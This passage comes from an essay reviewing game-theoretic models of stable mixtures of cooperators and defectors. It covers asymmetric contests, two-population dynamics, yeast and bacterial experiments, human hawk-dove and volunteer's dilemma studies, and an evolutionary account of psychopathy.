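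The cue doesn't need to be related to strength. The opposite rule, in which the owner yields to the newcomer, passes the same test. According to Parker and Rubenstein's *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts*, either rule can be an ESS, but only if fighting is damaging enough. The rule that newcomers yield is also less stable if the same individuals are always the newcomers, because an animal that can reproduce only by winning a site has little to lose by fighting for one.

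### Why randomising fails once roles are visible

Selten (1978; journal version 1980) showed in *A note on evolutionarily stable strategies in asymmetric animal conflicts* that when two opponents always have different roles, an ESS must be pure, meaning that it prescribes one definite action in each role.

Suppose everyone fights with a probability of 25%, whatever their role. A mutant that always fights as an owner but otherwise behaves like everyone else does as well as the residents, because fighting and yielding have the same expected payoff.

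In a contest without roles, such a mutant would do worse than a resident against other mutants, because two mutants would fight each other too often. Here, a mutant owner meets only newcomers, and mutant newcomers behave exactly like resident ones. The mutant therefore does as well as a resident against other mutants too, so the second part of the ESS definition fails. Geritz (2011) proves more generally that any alternative to an ESS of this kind must do strictly worse against it. This rules out randomising, because a player who randomises is indifferent between actions.

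The share of owners who fight can then drift upwards unchecked. Once it does, newcomers do better by yielding, and the more often they yield, the more owners gain by fighting.

### Two separate populations

The same process occurs when the roles belong to different populations. *Sampling Dynamics and Stable Mixing in Hawk–Dove Games* (Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber, 2021) uses the example of buyers and sellers bargaining over a house. Buyers meet only sellers, and each side can insist on a better price or give way.

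Let x be the share of cooperators in one population and y the share in the other. In the snowdrift game with b = 3 and c = 2, the replicator dynamics are

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − 2y)

dy/dt = y(1 − y)(1 − 2x)

Both populations are at rest when x and y are one half. Let u and v be small deviations of x and y from that point. Then u changes at a rate of about −v/2, and v at a rate of about −u/2, so the sum u + v shrinks at rate 1/2 while the difference u − v grows at the same rate. The resting point is therefore a saddle, which the populations approach from some directions and leave in others.

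If both populations start with 60% cooperators, both return to 50%. But if one starts at 51% and the other at 49%, they reach 99% and 1% after about 11 units of time. One population ends up cooperating and earning 1 per encounter, while the other defects and earns 3.

In a single population, extra cooperators make cooperation less rewarding for all cooperators, which corrects the excess. With two populations, such as buyers and sellers, extra cooperators among the buyers change only what sellers earn. More sellers then defect, which makes cooperation more rewarding for buyers, so the initial excess of cooperating buyers grows.

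Arigapudi and colleagues explain that this result doesn't depend on the replicator equation. It holds from almost any starting point, as long as the action with the higher payoff always spreads within each population. Laboratory groups who could see the exact payoffs also split this way.

People who see only a few encounters may behave differently. Suppose that two doves earn 1 each when they meet, and two hawks earn nothing. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk earns 1.2 and the dove earns 0.8. Playing hawk is then best only if more than 80% of opponents are doves. Suppose also that nearly all buyers are hawks and nearly all sellers are doves. Newcomers on each side choose the best reply to a sample of opponents, with half of them observing one opponent and half observing four.

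A new buyer who sees even one hawkish seller becomes a dove, whether the buyer samples one seller or four. Samples average 2.5 opponents, so dovish buyers appear at 2.5 times the frequency of hawkish sellers. A new seller who sees a dovish buyer becomes a hawk only if that buyer is the whole sample, so hawkish sellers appear at half the frequency of dovish buyers. Since 2.5 × 0.5 is more than 1, dovish buyers and hawkish sellers both become more common, and the one-sided arrangement breaks down.

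Arigapudi and colleagues found that both populations can then settle at a stable mixture, in which bargaining often fails. If everyone observes the same number of opponents, and that number is at least two, the populations still split. Newcomers who instead compare the payoffs others have obtained from each action can sustain a mixture even if all their samples are the same size, provided the samples are small. These results weaken the case against mixtures in two populations, but they depend on people continuing to act on very little information.

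### Signals and turn-taking

Ownership works like the coin toss that lets two players of chicken decide who acts. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium, in which each player acts on a signal and neither gains by ignoring it. *Strict and Symmetric Correlated Equilibria*, a paper on Selten's model, proves that the patterns of behaviour that can be ESSs in Selten's contests are exactly the symmetric correlated equilibria in which a player who ignored the signal would do worse. Independent randomising is also a correlated equilibrium, but it doesn't qualify because a player who departs from it loses nothing.

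Two drivers who met every winter could get the same result by taking turns to shovel, but strangers who meet only once don't know whose turn it is. If their roles are instead assigned at random in each encounter, they don't need to know, and over many encounters everyone gets a similar share of the better role. In two separate populations, the roles are fixed, so the cooperating side always earns less.

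### Which populations keep a mixture?

A mixture is safest in a single large population whose members can't tell who has which role. Microbes in a well-stirred flask come close to this. They number in the millions, so chance is very unlikely to eliminate either type unless one is extremely rare or the experimenter transfers only a few cells to the next flask. A change in payoffs or a new strategy is more likely to end the mixture. For example, individuals that invest an intermediate amount can make cooperators and defectors merge.

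In a small isolated group, chance can eliminate one of the two types. In the snowdrift game with b = 3 and c = 2, a mixture lasts 10,000 generations on average if the population has about 65 members. If the game accounts for only a tenth of fitness, the population needs about 300 members for the mixture to last that long. It must be larger still if one type is rare in the mixture, but can be smaller if mutation or migration brings lost types back.

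A large population doesn't keep a mixture stable when players can see who owns the site, who arrived first, or who is buying and who is selling. People nearly always differ in some such way, so a mixture among them is most likely to last when they can't see the difference or don't treat it as a reason to give way.

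## What do experiments with microbes show?

Microbes are convenient for testing this theory because a biologist can make a defector by deleting a single gene, mix it with its parent strain in any proportion, and count both types a day later, after several generations. To show that a mixture is stable, an experiment must show that each type gains when it is rare, but many show only that defectors' advantage shrinks as they spread.

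### Yeast that gives away its sugar

The best-known case is baker's yeast growing on sucrose. Yeast grows better on glucose and fructose, which it obtains by secreting invertase, an enzyme that splits sucrose into the two. The enzyme sits just outside the cell membrane, so most of the sugar it releases drifts away and feeds other cells. The cooperators are cells with a working copy of the gene *SUC2*, which make invertase. The defectors, which microbiologists usually call cheats, lack a working copy and make no invertase, but eat the sugar that others release.

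Jeff Gore, Hyun Youk and Alexander van Oudenaarden (2009), in *Snowdrift game dynamics and facultative cheating in yeast*, found that a cooperator captures only about 1% of the sugar it produces. They grew cooperator and defector strains together in shaken liquid, starting from different proportions and repeatedly diluting the cultures into fresh medium. Each strain spread when it was rare, and the cultures converged on roughly 30% cooperators.

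The researchers could also change the share of cooperators in the mixture. Their cooperators could not make the amino acid histidine, while their defectors could, so reducing the histidine in the medium handicapped cooperators and lowered their share. This handicap does not come from making invertase, but it has the same effect on the competition. Adding glucose also lowered the share of cooperators, because a cell that already has sugar gains less from the little it keeps of the sugar its invertase releases.

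Ordinary yeast cells make much less invertase when glucose is abundant. A cooperator surrounded by other cooperators therefore contributes less than one surrounded by defectors. Gore and his colleagues pointed out that a player in a snowdrift game should behave this way, and they call it "facultative cheating" in their paper's title.

### How keeping 1% can be enough

Their model explains why such a small retained share matters. Let f be the fraction of cooperators and e the share of its own sugar that a cooperator keeps. The rest goes into a pool that all cells share equally. Growth rises with the available sugar raised to the power a, and making invertase costs c:

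P_C = [e + f(1 − e)]^a − c

P_D = [f(1 − e)]^a

In the experiments, e was about 0.01 and a about 0.15. Returns diminish sharply at this value of a. A cell with 1% of the sugar available in a population of cooperators grows half as fast as a cell with all of it (0.01^0.15 ≈ 0.50).

A lone cooperator among defectors earns 0.50 − c, where c is the cost of cooperating, while the defectors earn 0. The cooperator can therefore invade if c is below 0.50. A lone defector among cooperators gets 99% as much sugar as they do and earns 0.9985, while the cooperators earn 1 − c. The defector can therefore invade if c is above 0.0015. Any cost between these limits gives a stable mixture.

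That is a range of more than 300 to one, but cooperators are scarce in most of it:

| Cost of making invertase | Share of cooperators at the mixture |
|---|---|
| 0.002 | 72% |
| 0.003 | 44% |
| 0.004 | 31% |
| 0.01 | 10% |
| 0.02 | 4% |
| 0.1 | 0.3% |

MacLean and colleagues, working with other strains, estimated that making invertase slows growth by about 4%. They grew both types on scarce glucose, which induces cooperators to make the enzyme, with no sucrose for it to split. At c = 0.04, the model predicts fewer than 2% cooperators, but Gore and his colleagues observed 30%. The two studies used different strains and conditions, and the model leaves out how cells adjust their invertase production. I would trust the model's explanation of why each type can invade the other, but not its prediction of the share of cooperators.

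In this model, cooperators and defectors coexist stably only if cooperators keep a share of the sugar for themselves and extra sugar brings diminishing returns in growth. If growth were proportional to sugar (a = 1), the payoff gap would be e − c at every mix, so one type would always win. If cooperators kept nothing (e = 0), everyone would have the same amount of sugar, so cooperators would always earn c less than defectors.

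The model also accounts for the effect of glucose. Suppose the medium supplies each cell with a tenth of the sugar that a population of cooperators would release. A lone cooperator then has 0.11 units of sugar, compared with 0.10 if it made no invertase, and the difference raises its growth by only about 0.010. It can invade only if making invertase reduces its growth by less than that. Without the extra glucose, it could invade even if the reduction were as large as 0.50.

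### Is the retained sugar assortment?

Cells in a shaken flask meet at random, but cooperators still get more sugar than defectors. If assortment means any process that gives cooperators more of the benefits of cooperation than defectors get, then cooperators' retention of 1% of the sugar is assortment, and the yeast experiments don't show that cooperators can survive without it.

Ross-Gillespie, Gardner and colleagues (2007), in *Frequency Dependence and Cooperation*, treat it this way. In their model, a cell's access to a shared product is

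r × its own production + (1 − r) × the population's average production

where r covers both the clustering of related cells and the failure of the product to spread. If every cell used only what it made itself, r would be 1, even if the cells were scattered at random. This is the same formula for access as in the yeast model, with r in place of e.

They also show that a mixture can persist without diminishing returns. In their numerical example, growth is proportional to access, and cooperating halves growth. With r = 0.2 and 25% cooperators, a defector has access to 0.2 units and a cooperator to 0.4, but the cost of cooperating reduces the cooperator's effective access to 0.2, so the two types grow equally well. When cooperators are more common, each loses more growth by cooperating, so defectors grow faster. A fixed cost, as in the yeast model, could not have this effect. If r is zero,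 however, defectors grow twice as fast as cooperators at every mix.

MacLean and colleagues likewise suggest that access to glucose may be structured in liquid yeast cultures even when the cells are well mixed. In *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics*, Sanchez and Gore (2013) call preferential access to the sugar essential to the dynamics they observed.

Other biologists define assortment by who interacts with whom. *Competitive environments sustain costly altruism with negligible assortment of interactions* measures it by how strongly the identities of interacting partners are correlated. By that measure, a well-shaken flask has no assortment, however much sugar each producer keeps. *Pleiotropy, cooperation, and the social evolution of genetic architecture* similarly separates a producer's own share of the benefit from relatedness. In its model, N individuals share a benefit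 b equally, and the producer's own portion, b/N, is subtracted from the cost of production, c. Relatedness applies only to what the others receive. If b/N exceeds c, producing is in an individual's own interest even among non-relatives.

I think this second usage is clearer, but the choice matters less than it seems, because both sides can accept that yeast cooperators survive because each gets back a little of what it makes. In a group of 100 that shares everything equally, each contributor gets back 1% of what it produces, much as a yeast cell does. Archetti and Scheuring say that such group games need no assortment, but cooperators survive in them only because each belongs to the group that shares its contribution.

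The result still shows that cooperators in the flask don't need other cooperators as neighbours. Yeast cells that grow in clumps do benefit from such neighbours, and *Competition for nutritional resources masks the true frequency of bacterial mutants* notes that clumps have an advantage over non-producers when sucrose is scarce. If the cells in a clump are relatives, clumping is a form of assortment by either definition.

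Archetti and Scheuring also apply their argument too broadly. Some *Salmonella* cells burst to release a toxin that helps the surviving cells. Martin Ackermann and colleagues argued in 2008 that this self-sacrifice persists only if the bacteria live in competing groups, which is a form of assortment. Archetti and Scheuring reply that the benefit has diminishing returns, so cooperators and defectors could coexist without assortment. But such a mixture still requires the first contributor to gain from contributing, and a cell that has burst gains nothing. The benefit has to go disproportionately to its relatives, so I find Ackermann's explanation more convincing.

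### When mixed populations grow best

MacLean and colleagues studied yeast mainly on agar, a jelly on which cells stay where they land. On sucrose, cooperators grown alone grew at up to 0.56 doublings per hour and defectors grown alone at 0.46. Defectors can grow without cooperators because yeast can also take up sucrose directly, though less efficiently.

The researchers then put 20 drops of yeast on each plate. On some plates every drop contained both strains, and on others each drop contained only one. In both arrangements, cooperators' relative fitness fell as they became more common. The two types would have done equally well at about 38% cooperators when the strains shared drops and 46% when they were separate, as expected if separation lets cooperators keep more of their sugar. These shares come from curves fitted to single rounds of growth, and the researchers did not observe populations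 settling at them.

The surprise was in the total growth. Plates that contained both strains produced more cells from the same sugar than plates with only cooperators. The model that MacLean and colleagues built from yeast biochemistry reproduces this with three ingredients:

- Yeast uses sugar wastefully when it is abundant. A population of cooperators releases a large burst of glucose and burns through it, while a population with some defectors releases it more slowly and gets more growth from it.
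- Cooperators adjust their production to glucose and not to sucrose, so they continue to make invertase after the sucrose has run out. In the terms of the snowdrift story, they go on shovelling after the road is clear.
- The strains are imperfectly mixed, so some cells are exposed to more of the glucose burst than others.

In the model, removing any one of these three conditions makes universal cooperation best again. The researchers could test two of them. Mixed populations lost their advantage at a very low sucrose concentration (0.01%), where yeast wastes little sugar, and regained it at 0.1%. In well-shaken liquid cultures, the researchers found no sign that mixed populations grew best.

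MacLean and colleagues presented the result as a challenge to the usual snowdrift game, in which everyone does best if all cooperate. They noted that game theory could account for it if a cooperator and a defector together earned more than two cooperators (S + T > 2R), but considered such games too crude to describe their yeast. Archetti and Scheuring object to using a two-player game at all, because yeast cells share sugar with many neighbours, and in a nonlinear public goods game the best share of cooperators is often below 100%. They criticise Gore's paper for the same reason, although its model already has a pool shared by the whole population and a nonlinear benefit. *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies* describes Gore's result as consistent with both kinds of game.

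Archetti and Scheuring are right that a group game can have this property, as the volunteer's dilemma does. But that doesn't explain why the effect disappeared when the yeast was well shaken or sucrose was very scarce. If universal cooperation wastes invertase on a plate, it should waste it in a shaken tube too. The biochemical model predicted both results and offers an explanation for them. However, the evidence from shaken tubes is fairly weak, because it rests on finding no difference in an experiment repeated three times.

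In the biochemical model, the mixture that selection produces grows more than a population of only cooperators, though less than the best mixture would. Archetti and Scheuring cite a second example, in which bacteria exposed to an antibiotic grew best when resistant cells that helped others were mixed with cells that didn't help. In most of the other experiments described here, defectors reduced growth or left it about the same.

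### Losing an advantage without losing the contest

The bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* needs iron, which is mostly insoluble. It releases siderophores, molecules that bind the iron and make it available to any nearby cell with the right receptor. Bacteria that make no siderophores can use those of their neighbours, so they are defectors.

Ross-Gillespie and colleagues asked whether frequency dependence could arise here without a retained share. Suppose cooperators grow at rate 1 and defectors at rate 1 + β. After a time T, the ratio of defectors to cooperators has multiplied by

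exp(βT)

Populations with more cooperators have more usable iron and keep growing for longer, so T is larger when defectors are rare. With β = 0.1, for example, the ratio grows by a factor of 2.7 if growth lasts 10 time units and by a factor of 1.6 if it lasts 5. Defectors therefore gain less when they are common, but they always gain, because exp(βT) is greater than 1 whenever β is positive. The model has negative frequency dependence but still ends with a population of only defectors.

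To test whether defectors' advantage shrinks as they become more common, researchers grew three pairs of cooperator and defector strains in shaken tubes for 24 hours, at starting ratios from one defector per 1,000 cooperators to 100 defectors per cooperator. If the advantage were the same at every ratio, raising the starting ratio of defectors to cooperators tenfold would raise the final ratio tenfold. The final ratio instead rose about 5.4-fold, 8.5-fold and 6.9-fold for the three pairs, so the advantage shrank as defectors became more common. Cultures that started with mostly defectors also ended with roughly a tenth as many cells as those that started with very few.

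The model predicts a weaker effect if growth stops early. The researchers compared cultures of the first pair after 6 and 24 hours. A tenfold increase in the starting ratio produced a 9.3-fold increase in the final ratio after 6 hours, which was not clearly different from tenfold, and a 6.9-fold increase after 24 hours.

In two of the three pairs, defectors did at least as well as cooperators even when defectors were common, so these pairs give no evidence of a stable mixture. In the first pair, defectors did better than cooperators when rare and significantly worse when common, as a stable mixture requires. The growth model can't explain this reversal. A handicap in the defector strain would reduce β, but a negative β would make defectors lose at every frequency. Something else must have helped rare cooperators. Perhaps they kept some of their own siderophores, but the experiment wasn't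 designed to test this.

Ross-Gillespie and colleagues expected defectors to take over in the other two pairs unless groups of bacteria competed with one another. They noted that doctors often find siderophore-deficient strains, usually without cooperators, in the lungs of patients with late-stage cystic fibrosis.

They also counted at least 12 studies, covering seven microbial species, in which defectors lost relative fitness as they became more common. This is good evidence that negative frequency dependence is widespread in the laboratory, but it isn't good evidence that stable mixtures are. Most of the studies hadn't tested what caused the effect.

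### Two outcomes from one ancestor

One experiment with the fungus *Neurospora crassa* produced both outcomes. Neighbouring colonies can fuse, and their nuclei then share one body and compete to get into its spores. Defectors are nuclei that put less into the shared body and more into entering spores.

In *Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters*, Bastiaans, Debets and Aanen (2016) evolved eight cultures from a strain that could fuse and eight from a mutant that could not. At each of 31 transfers they mixed the spores thoroughly and spread them densely on fresh medium. Spore production fell to about a third on average in the cultures that could fuse, and did not change significantly in the others.

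Defectors had appeared by mutation in all eight cultures that could fuse. When the researchers crossed some of them with the ancestor, half the offspring were defectors, as expected if a single mutation was responsible. These defectors could therefore have arisen in a single step, without the gradual splitting that some models of continuous investment describe.

After ten more transfers, seven of the eight cultures still contained both types. Bastiaans and colleagues tested defectors from two cultures at different starting proportions. Defectors from a culture where they had stayed at a low frequency throughout gained only when they were rare and lost when they were most common. Defectors from the culture they had taken over gained at every proportion tested.

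The difference fits the theory well, but its cause is unclear. Cooperators in the first culture may have evolved some resistance to the defectors living among them. If so, the mixture depends on how both types have changed, and the payoffs that sustain it might not have existed at the start.

*Pseudomonas* also secretes enzymes that digest protein outside the cell. *Behavioral heterogeneity in quorum sensing can stabilize social cooperation in microbial populations* tests two kinds of defector against cooperators that make such an enzyme. A mutant that always cheated kept its advantage. A "conditional defector", which makes some enzyme when it is common, outgrew cooperators only if it started below about 25% of the population. Its advantage shrank partly because it began making the enzyme, so this is not a contest between two fixed types.

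### Density changes the mixture

In the 2009 yeast experiments, each round of growth began with the same density of cells. Sanchez and Gore instead diluted every culture 667-fold each day, so a culture that had grown poorly began the next day with fewer cells.

Yeast cells depend on one another to grow on sucrose. When cooperators are sparse, the medium contains little glucose, and the small amount they keep gives them an advantage over defectors. When cooperators are dense, there is enough glucose for all the cells, and defectors grow faster. A rise in defectors therefore reduces glucose production, which slows growth until cooperators regain the advantage. A similar feedback sustains cooperators in the model by Hauert, Holmes and Doebeli in which defection shrinks the population.

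For five days, Sanchez and Gore followed 60 cultures that differed in starting density and share of cooperators. Those that started with enough cells spiralled towards a mixture with 8.6% cooperators. Those that started too sparse died out because they had too few cooperators to feed the population, even though the share of cooperators was rising.

At the stable mixture, more than 90% of the cells were defectors, yet the cultures reached about 57,800 cells per microlitre, almost as many as the 59,600 reached by cooperators alone. But the mixed cultures were much more fragile. When the researchers diluted the cultures 32,000-fold on a single day, all six cultures of cooperators recovered and all six mixed cultures died out. Across a range of dilutions, the most severe that mixed cultures could withstand was only about a fifth as severe as the most that cooperators could.

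The number of cooperators explains most of this. After a normal dilution, a culture of only cooperators starts the day with about 89 cooperators per microlitre and a mixed culture with about 7, and both are enough for growth. After the 32,000-fold dilution, the numbers are about 1.9 and 0.16, and the mixed culture has too few cooperators to restart growth.

Mixed cultures also needed time to adjust. When the daily dilution rose from 667-fold to 1,739-fold in one step, only one of six mixed cultures survived, but all six survived when it rose in two steps ten days apart. All the cooperator-only cultures survived both treatments. Comparing average payoffs under ordinary conditions would not reveal this difference, because the two kinds of culture are then nearly equally productive.

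In *Population density constrains coexistence of cooperative and cheating Kluyveromyces lactis*, Zorrilla González and Travisano (2026) tested how population density affects coexistence in a system where cells share no food or enzyme. Cooperators of this yeast species form clusters, called snowflakes, that sink quickly but grow more slowly than single cells. Defectors are single cells that sink quickly only if they attach to a snowflake. Each day the researchers let a sample settle for seven minutes and used only the bottom layer to start the next culture, so cells had to sink to survive.

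Some samples were diluted before the settling stage so that the two types would meet less often. Defectors in these samples sank less well and declined faster, while snowflakes sank equally well at every density. As in the sucrose experiments, defectors did better in denser populations.

Zorrilla González and Travisano describe the interaction as a snowdrift game, but their evidence for a stable mixture is weak. Defectors declined at every density over the 15-day experiment. The researchers estimated the equilibrium shares by extending fitted curves beyond the data, and they treat these estimates as rough projections. They also used the same starting proportions at every density, so they did not test whether defectors increase when they start out rare.

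### Do wild yeasts contain both types?

MacLean and colleagues wrote that about 10% of yeast strains make no invertase, and took this as a sign that cooperators and defectors also coexist outside the laboratory.

Bozdag and Greig (2014), in *The genetics of a putative social trait in natural populations of yeast*, doubted that non-producers persist in nature by exploiting producers. In the earlier survey of 91 strains, many of the non-producers came from places with little sucrose, such as olive-processing sites. A strain that never encounters sucrose may lose the gene because the enzyme that digests sucrose is useless there. People have also moved baker's yeast around the world for thousands of years, so two strains found together may not have evolved together.

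Bozdag and Greig therefore tested 110 strains from natural habitats. Most belonged to a wild relative of baker's yeast that lives on oak and maple trees and that people don't use for brewing or baking. If social conflict maintained both types, some strains from the same habitat should have been defectors, but all 110 made invertase. If one strain in ten were a defector, the chance of finding none among 110 independent strains would be about one in 100,000. The only strains with extra copies of the invertase gene came from palm nectar, which is rich in sucrose. They concluded that differences in local food explain the variation better than cheating does.

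Their survey can't rule out defectors that are very rare, or that appear briefly and die out, but it undermines the most obvious example of the yeast mixture in nature. Conditions in the wild may also differ greatly from those in the flask. Wild strains made so much more invertase than the standard laboratory cooperator that Bozdag and Greig had to dilute their samples to measure it, so the costs and benefits measured in the laboratory may not hold for wild yeast.

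## What does the evidence from people show?

People can change their behaviour much faster than they reproduce, so a group can reach a mixture by learning. Laboratory experiments test whether people switch to whatever earns more and whether the group settles at the predicted mixture. Some researchers also use negative frequency dependence to explain psychopathy, a lasting personality difference. The biological form of this proposal depends on how many children people have, so it needs a different kind of evidence.

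### Hawks and doves in continuous time

Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011), in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, had students play a hawk-dove game on computers. A hawk earned 15 against a dove (T) and 0 against another hawk (P). A dove earned 9 against another dove (R) and 3 against a hawk (S). The stable mixture for these payoffs is one third doves and two thirds hawks. Everyone then earns 5 on average, although everyone would earn 9 if they all played dove.

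Seven sessions had 12 players and one had 10. Each session had 20 two-minute periods, and players could switch between hawk and dove at any time during a period. A screen showed them their own earnings and what the others were doing on average.

In half of the periods, each player played against all the others at once and earned the average payoff. In the other half, each player belonged to one of two groups and played only against the other group. Players knew that both arrangements were possible, but the researchers never told them which one was in use.

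The two arrangements should produce different results. A single population should settle at the mixture. Two populations should move away from it, as with the buyers and sellers described earlier, until one group plays hawk and the other plays dove. The observed figures are estimates for the end of a period:

| | One population, predicted | One population, observed | Two populations, predicted | Two populations, observed |
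|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of hawks | 67% | 69% | 50% | 58% |
| Difference between the groups in share of hawks | 21 points | 23 points | 100 points | 60 points |
| Average payoff | 5 | 4.9 | 9 | 6.9 |
| Inequality of earnings (Gini coefficient) | 0 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.28 |

(In a single population the groups are only labels, and the 21 points are what chance alone would produce in groups of six.)

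A single population reached the mixture within a few seconds and stayed close to it. Oprea and colleagues never saw more dove play than predicted, even though more of it would have made everyone better off. With two populations, one group moved toward hawk and the other toward dove, but they had not separated completely after two minutes. Typically, one member of the hawk group was still playing dove, and one or two members of the dove group were still playing hawk. The dove group may have been less consistent because its members had less to gain from playing their role. Playing dove against a group of hawks earns only 3 more than playing hawk, whereas playing hawk against a group of doves earns 6 more than playing dove.

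This is strong evidence for the theory, because the same people had the same payoffs and saw the same screen in both arrangements. Generosity or a dislike of risk might shift the share of hawks, but neither explains why the groups separated in one arrangement and not in the other.

People need time to adjust. Oprea and colleagues describe 1996 experiments in which Daniel Friedman gave players only 10 to 16 rounds of each game. When two populations played hawk-dove, they stayed near the mixture in 81% of cases but came within one player of the predicted split in only 14%.

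The two populations in these experiments had identical payoffs. In *Beyond Hawks and Doves*, Blázquez de Paz, Bigoni and Le Coq study two populations of unequal strength competing for a scarce resource. They argue that inequality need not make coordination harder, partly because the weaker side loses less when coordination fails.

### Did the hawks stay hawks?

In a group of 12 people, two thirds of the choices could be hawk because eight people always play hawk and four always play dove, or because all 12 play hawk two thirds of the time. Oprea and colleagues report that their data tend to support widespread specialisation, in which many people keep to one strategy, as Friedman's earlier experiments did.

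An earlier version of the paper, Henwood, Friedman and Oprea (2009), *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, gives one sign of lasting differences between players. It covers four sessions that began with ten single-population periods. Players whose group later became the more hawkish one had already spent more time as hawks in those periods. If everyone had been mixing in the same way, the two groups should not have differed.

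The payoffs also give players a slight reason to specialise, because nobody plays against themselves. Suppose eight of the 12 players are hawks. Each hawk meets seven hawks and four doves and earns 5.45, but would earn 5.18 as a dove. Each dove meets eight hawks and three doves and earns 4.64, but would earn 4.09 as a hawk. Nobody gains by switching, even though hawks earn more than doves.

Henwood and colleagues also ran three sessions in which they reshuffled the two groups before every two-population period. The results were noisier, but the share of hawks was still, on average, 45 percentage points higher in one group than in the other. So the split didn't depend on the same two groups playing each other for a long time. This specialisation differs from a biological polymorphism in that it lasted about an hour and people could switch at any time.

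### Volunteers in small and large groups

In the equilibrium of the volunteer's dilemma, each person volunteers less often as the group grows, and the group is more likely to end up without a volunteer. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, found that people did volunteer less often in larger groups. But contrary to the prediction, larger groups were less likely to end up without a volunteer.

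*Application: Quantal Response Equilibrium and the Volunteer's Dilemma*, a reanalysis of their data, reports that everyone received 1 if somebody volunteered and 0.2 if nobody did. Volunteering cost 0.2, a quarter of the 0.8 that each person gained when somebody volunteered. Groups had two to 12 members, and each participant made 20 decisions.

The reanalysis fits a model in which people usually choose the option that pays more but sometimes choose the other, especially when the difference is small. The fitted shares of volunteers also imply how often a group would have none:

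| Group size | Volunteers at equilibrium | Volunteers in the fitted model | Chance of no volunteer at equilibrium | Chance of no volunteer in the fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 67% | 6% | 11% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 6 | 24% | 31% | 19% | 11% |
| 9 | 16% | 24% | 21% | 9% |
| 12 | 12% | 20% | 22% | 7% |

Inconsistent choices move the share of volunteers towards one half, so people volunteer less than at equilibrium in pairs and more in groups of six or more. In a large group, a small increase in this share greatly reduces the chance that nobody volunteers. With 12 members, raising the share from 12% to 20% cuts that chance by about two thirds.

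These larger groups were not at a stable mixture, because defectors earned more than volunteers. With 20% volunteering in groups of 12, a volunteer earns 0.80 under the fitted model and a defector earns about 0.93 on average. If people had kept moving towards the better-paid option, volunteering would have fallen further.

In *Yes, I'll do it*, Kopányi-Peuker (2018) ran a larger experiment that was truly one-shot. 648 people at universities in Amsterdam and Valencia each made a single decision. Everyone in a group received €10 if at least one member volunteered, and volunteering cost €5 in some groups and €8 in others.

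| Group size | Volunteers at a cost of €5 | Equilibrium | Volunteers at a cost of €8 | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31% | 29% | 20% | 11% |
| 15 | 20% | 5% | 11% | 1.6% |
| 39 | 23% | 1.8% | 23% | 0.6% |
| About 100 | 21% | 0.7% | 18% | 0.2% |

Volunteering did not fall steadily with group size here. In groups of three, when volunteering cost €5, 33% of groups had no volunteer, close to the 35% predicted at equilibrium. In the largest groups, roughly a fifth of people volunteered, although the predicted share was less than one in a hundred.

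All 16 groups with 15 or more members had a volunteer. There was only one group of each of the largest sizes, but the 12 groups of 15 alone are strong evidence against the equilibrium prediction. If people had volunteered at the predicted rates, the chance of all 12 having a volunteer would have been about two in a million.

The extra volunteers made their groups better off than at equilibrium. In the group of about 100 with a cost of €5, people earned about €8.90 on average, compared with €5 at equilibrium. But about 20 people in that group each paid €5 to provide something that one of them could have provided alone. Concern for the group doesn't explain so many volunteers unless people badly underestimated how many others would volunteer, or valued volunteering for its own sake.

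Lack of experience may be part of the explanation. Hawk-dove players saw their earnings continuously and matched the prediction closely, while Kopányi-Peuker's participants had no chance to learn that others would volunteer. But the games and payoffs also differed, so comparing the experiments can't isolate the effect of feedback.

Famous experiments on bystanders in emergencies can't show whether larger groups fail to help more often. Kopányi-Peuker points out that each group in John Darley and Bibb Latané's 1968 study had only one real participant. The others were part of the set-up, so the study measured how often an individual helped, not how often someone helped in a group whose members were all free to choose.

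The problem changes again when people can wait before volunteering. In an experiment by Babcock and colleagues, described by Kopányi-Peuker, groups of three had two minutes for someone to volunteer. About 84% of groups got a volunteer, but in roughly two thirds of those, the volunteer acted only at the last moment.

Goeree and colleagues found that participants' rates of volunteering varied more than they would have if everyone had volunteered with the same probability. Their extended models let people vary by degrees in how much they enjoy volunteering or dislike volunteering unnecessarily, and the researchers did not conclude that there were two fixed types. Kopányi-Peuker's experiment can't distinguish fixed types from people who randomise, because each person decided only once.

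### Snowdrift with the same partner

The experiment that most directly compares snowdrift with the prisoner's dilemma used repeated games, not one-shot encounters. In *Human cooperation in social dilemmas* (Kümmerli, Colliard and colleagues, 2007), 48 pairs of students in Lausanne each played one of the two games for 12 rounds, without knowing who their partner was or when the game would end.

The snowdrift game used b = 3 and c = 2, with payoffs multiplied by 100, so the predicted one-shot mixture is half cooperators. Players cooperated 48% of the time. In the prisoner's dilemma, where the one-shot prediction is no cooperation, they cooperated 29% of the time.

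Repeated play could easily produce the same 48%, so the figure is not clear support for the theory. For example, two players who took turns shovelling would also cooperate half the time. The prisoner's dilemma result shows that something beyond the one-shot payoffs affected players' choices. The prizes also created different incentives from those in the theory, because only the four highest earners in each game won money.

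Kümmerli and colleagues tried to identify each player's strategy from what the player did after defecting on a cooperator. They labelled players who usually switched to cooperation "Tit-for-Tat-like", because these players were copying their partner's last move. They labelled players who usually defected again "Pavlovian", because these players were repeating a move that had earned a high payoff. In the snowdrift game, they classed 12 players as Tit-for-Tat-like, 17 as Pavlovian and 19 as neither.

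This method cannot show whether players specialised. Someone who defected in every round would count as Pavlovian, and someone who always cooperated would count as having no defined strategy. The experiment shows that people cooperate more in a snowdrift game than in a prisoner's dilemma when they keep the same partner, but it is weak evidence for a stable mixture among strangers.

### Is psychopathy a rare strategy?

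Psychopaths manipulate others and feel little guilt or empathy. Psychopathy overlaps with antisocial personality disorder, a diagnosis based more on a history of harmful or criminal behaviour. In *Is it good to be bad?*, Ene, Wong and Salali review the debate over whether psychopathy is simply a disorder or an evolved strategy that gains short-term rewards through deception.

Mealey (1995), in *The Sociobiology of Sociopathy*, argued that sociopathy is partly a strategy. In this account, people who exploit others do well while they are rare, because most people they meet are trusting. As exploiters become more common, other people become more wary, and exploiting them works less well.

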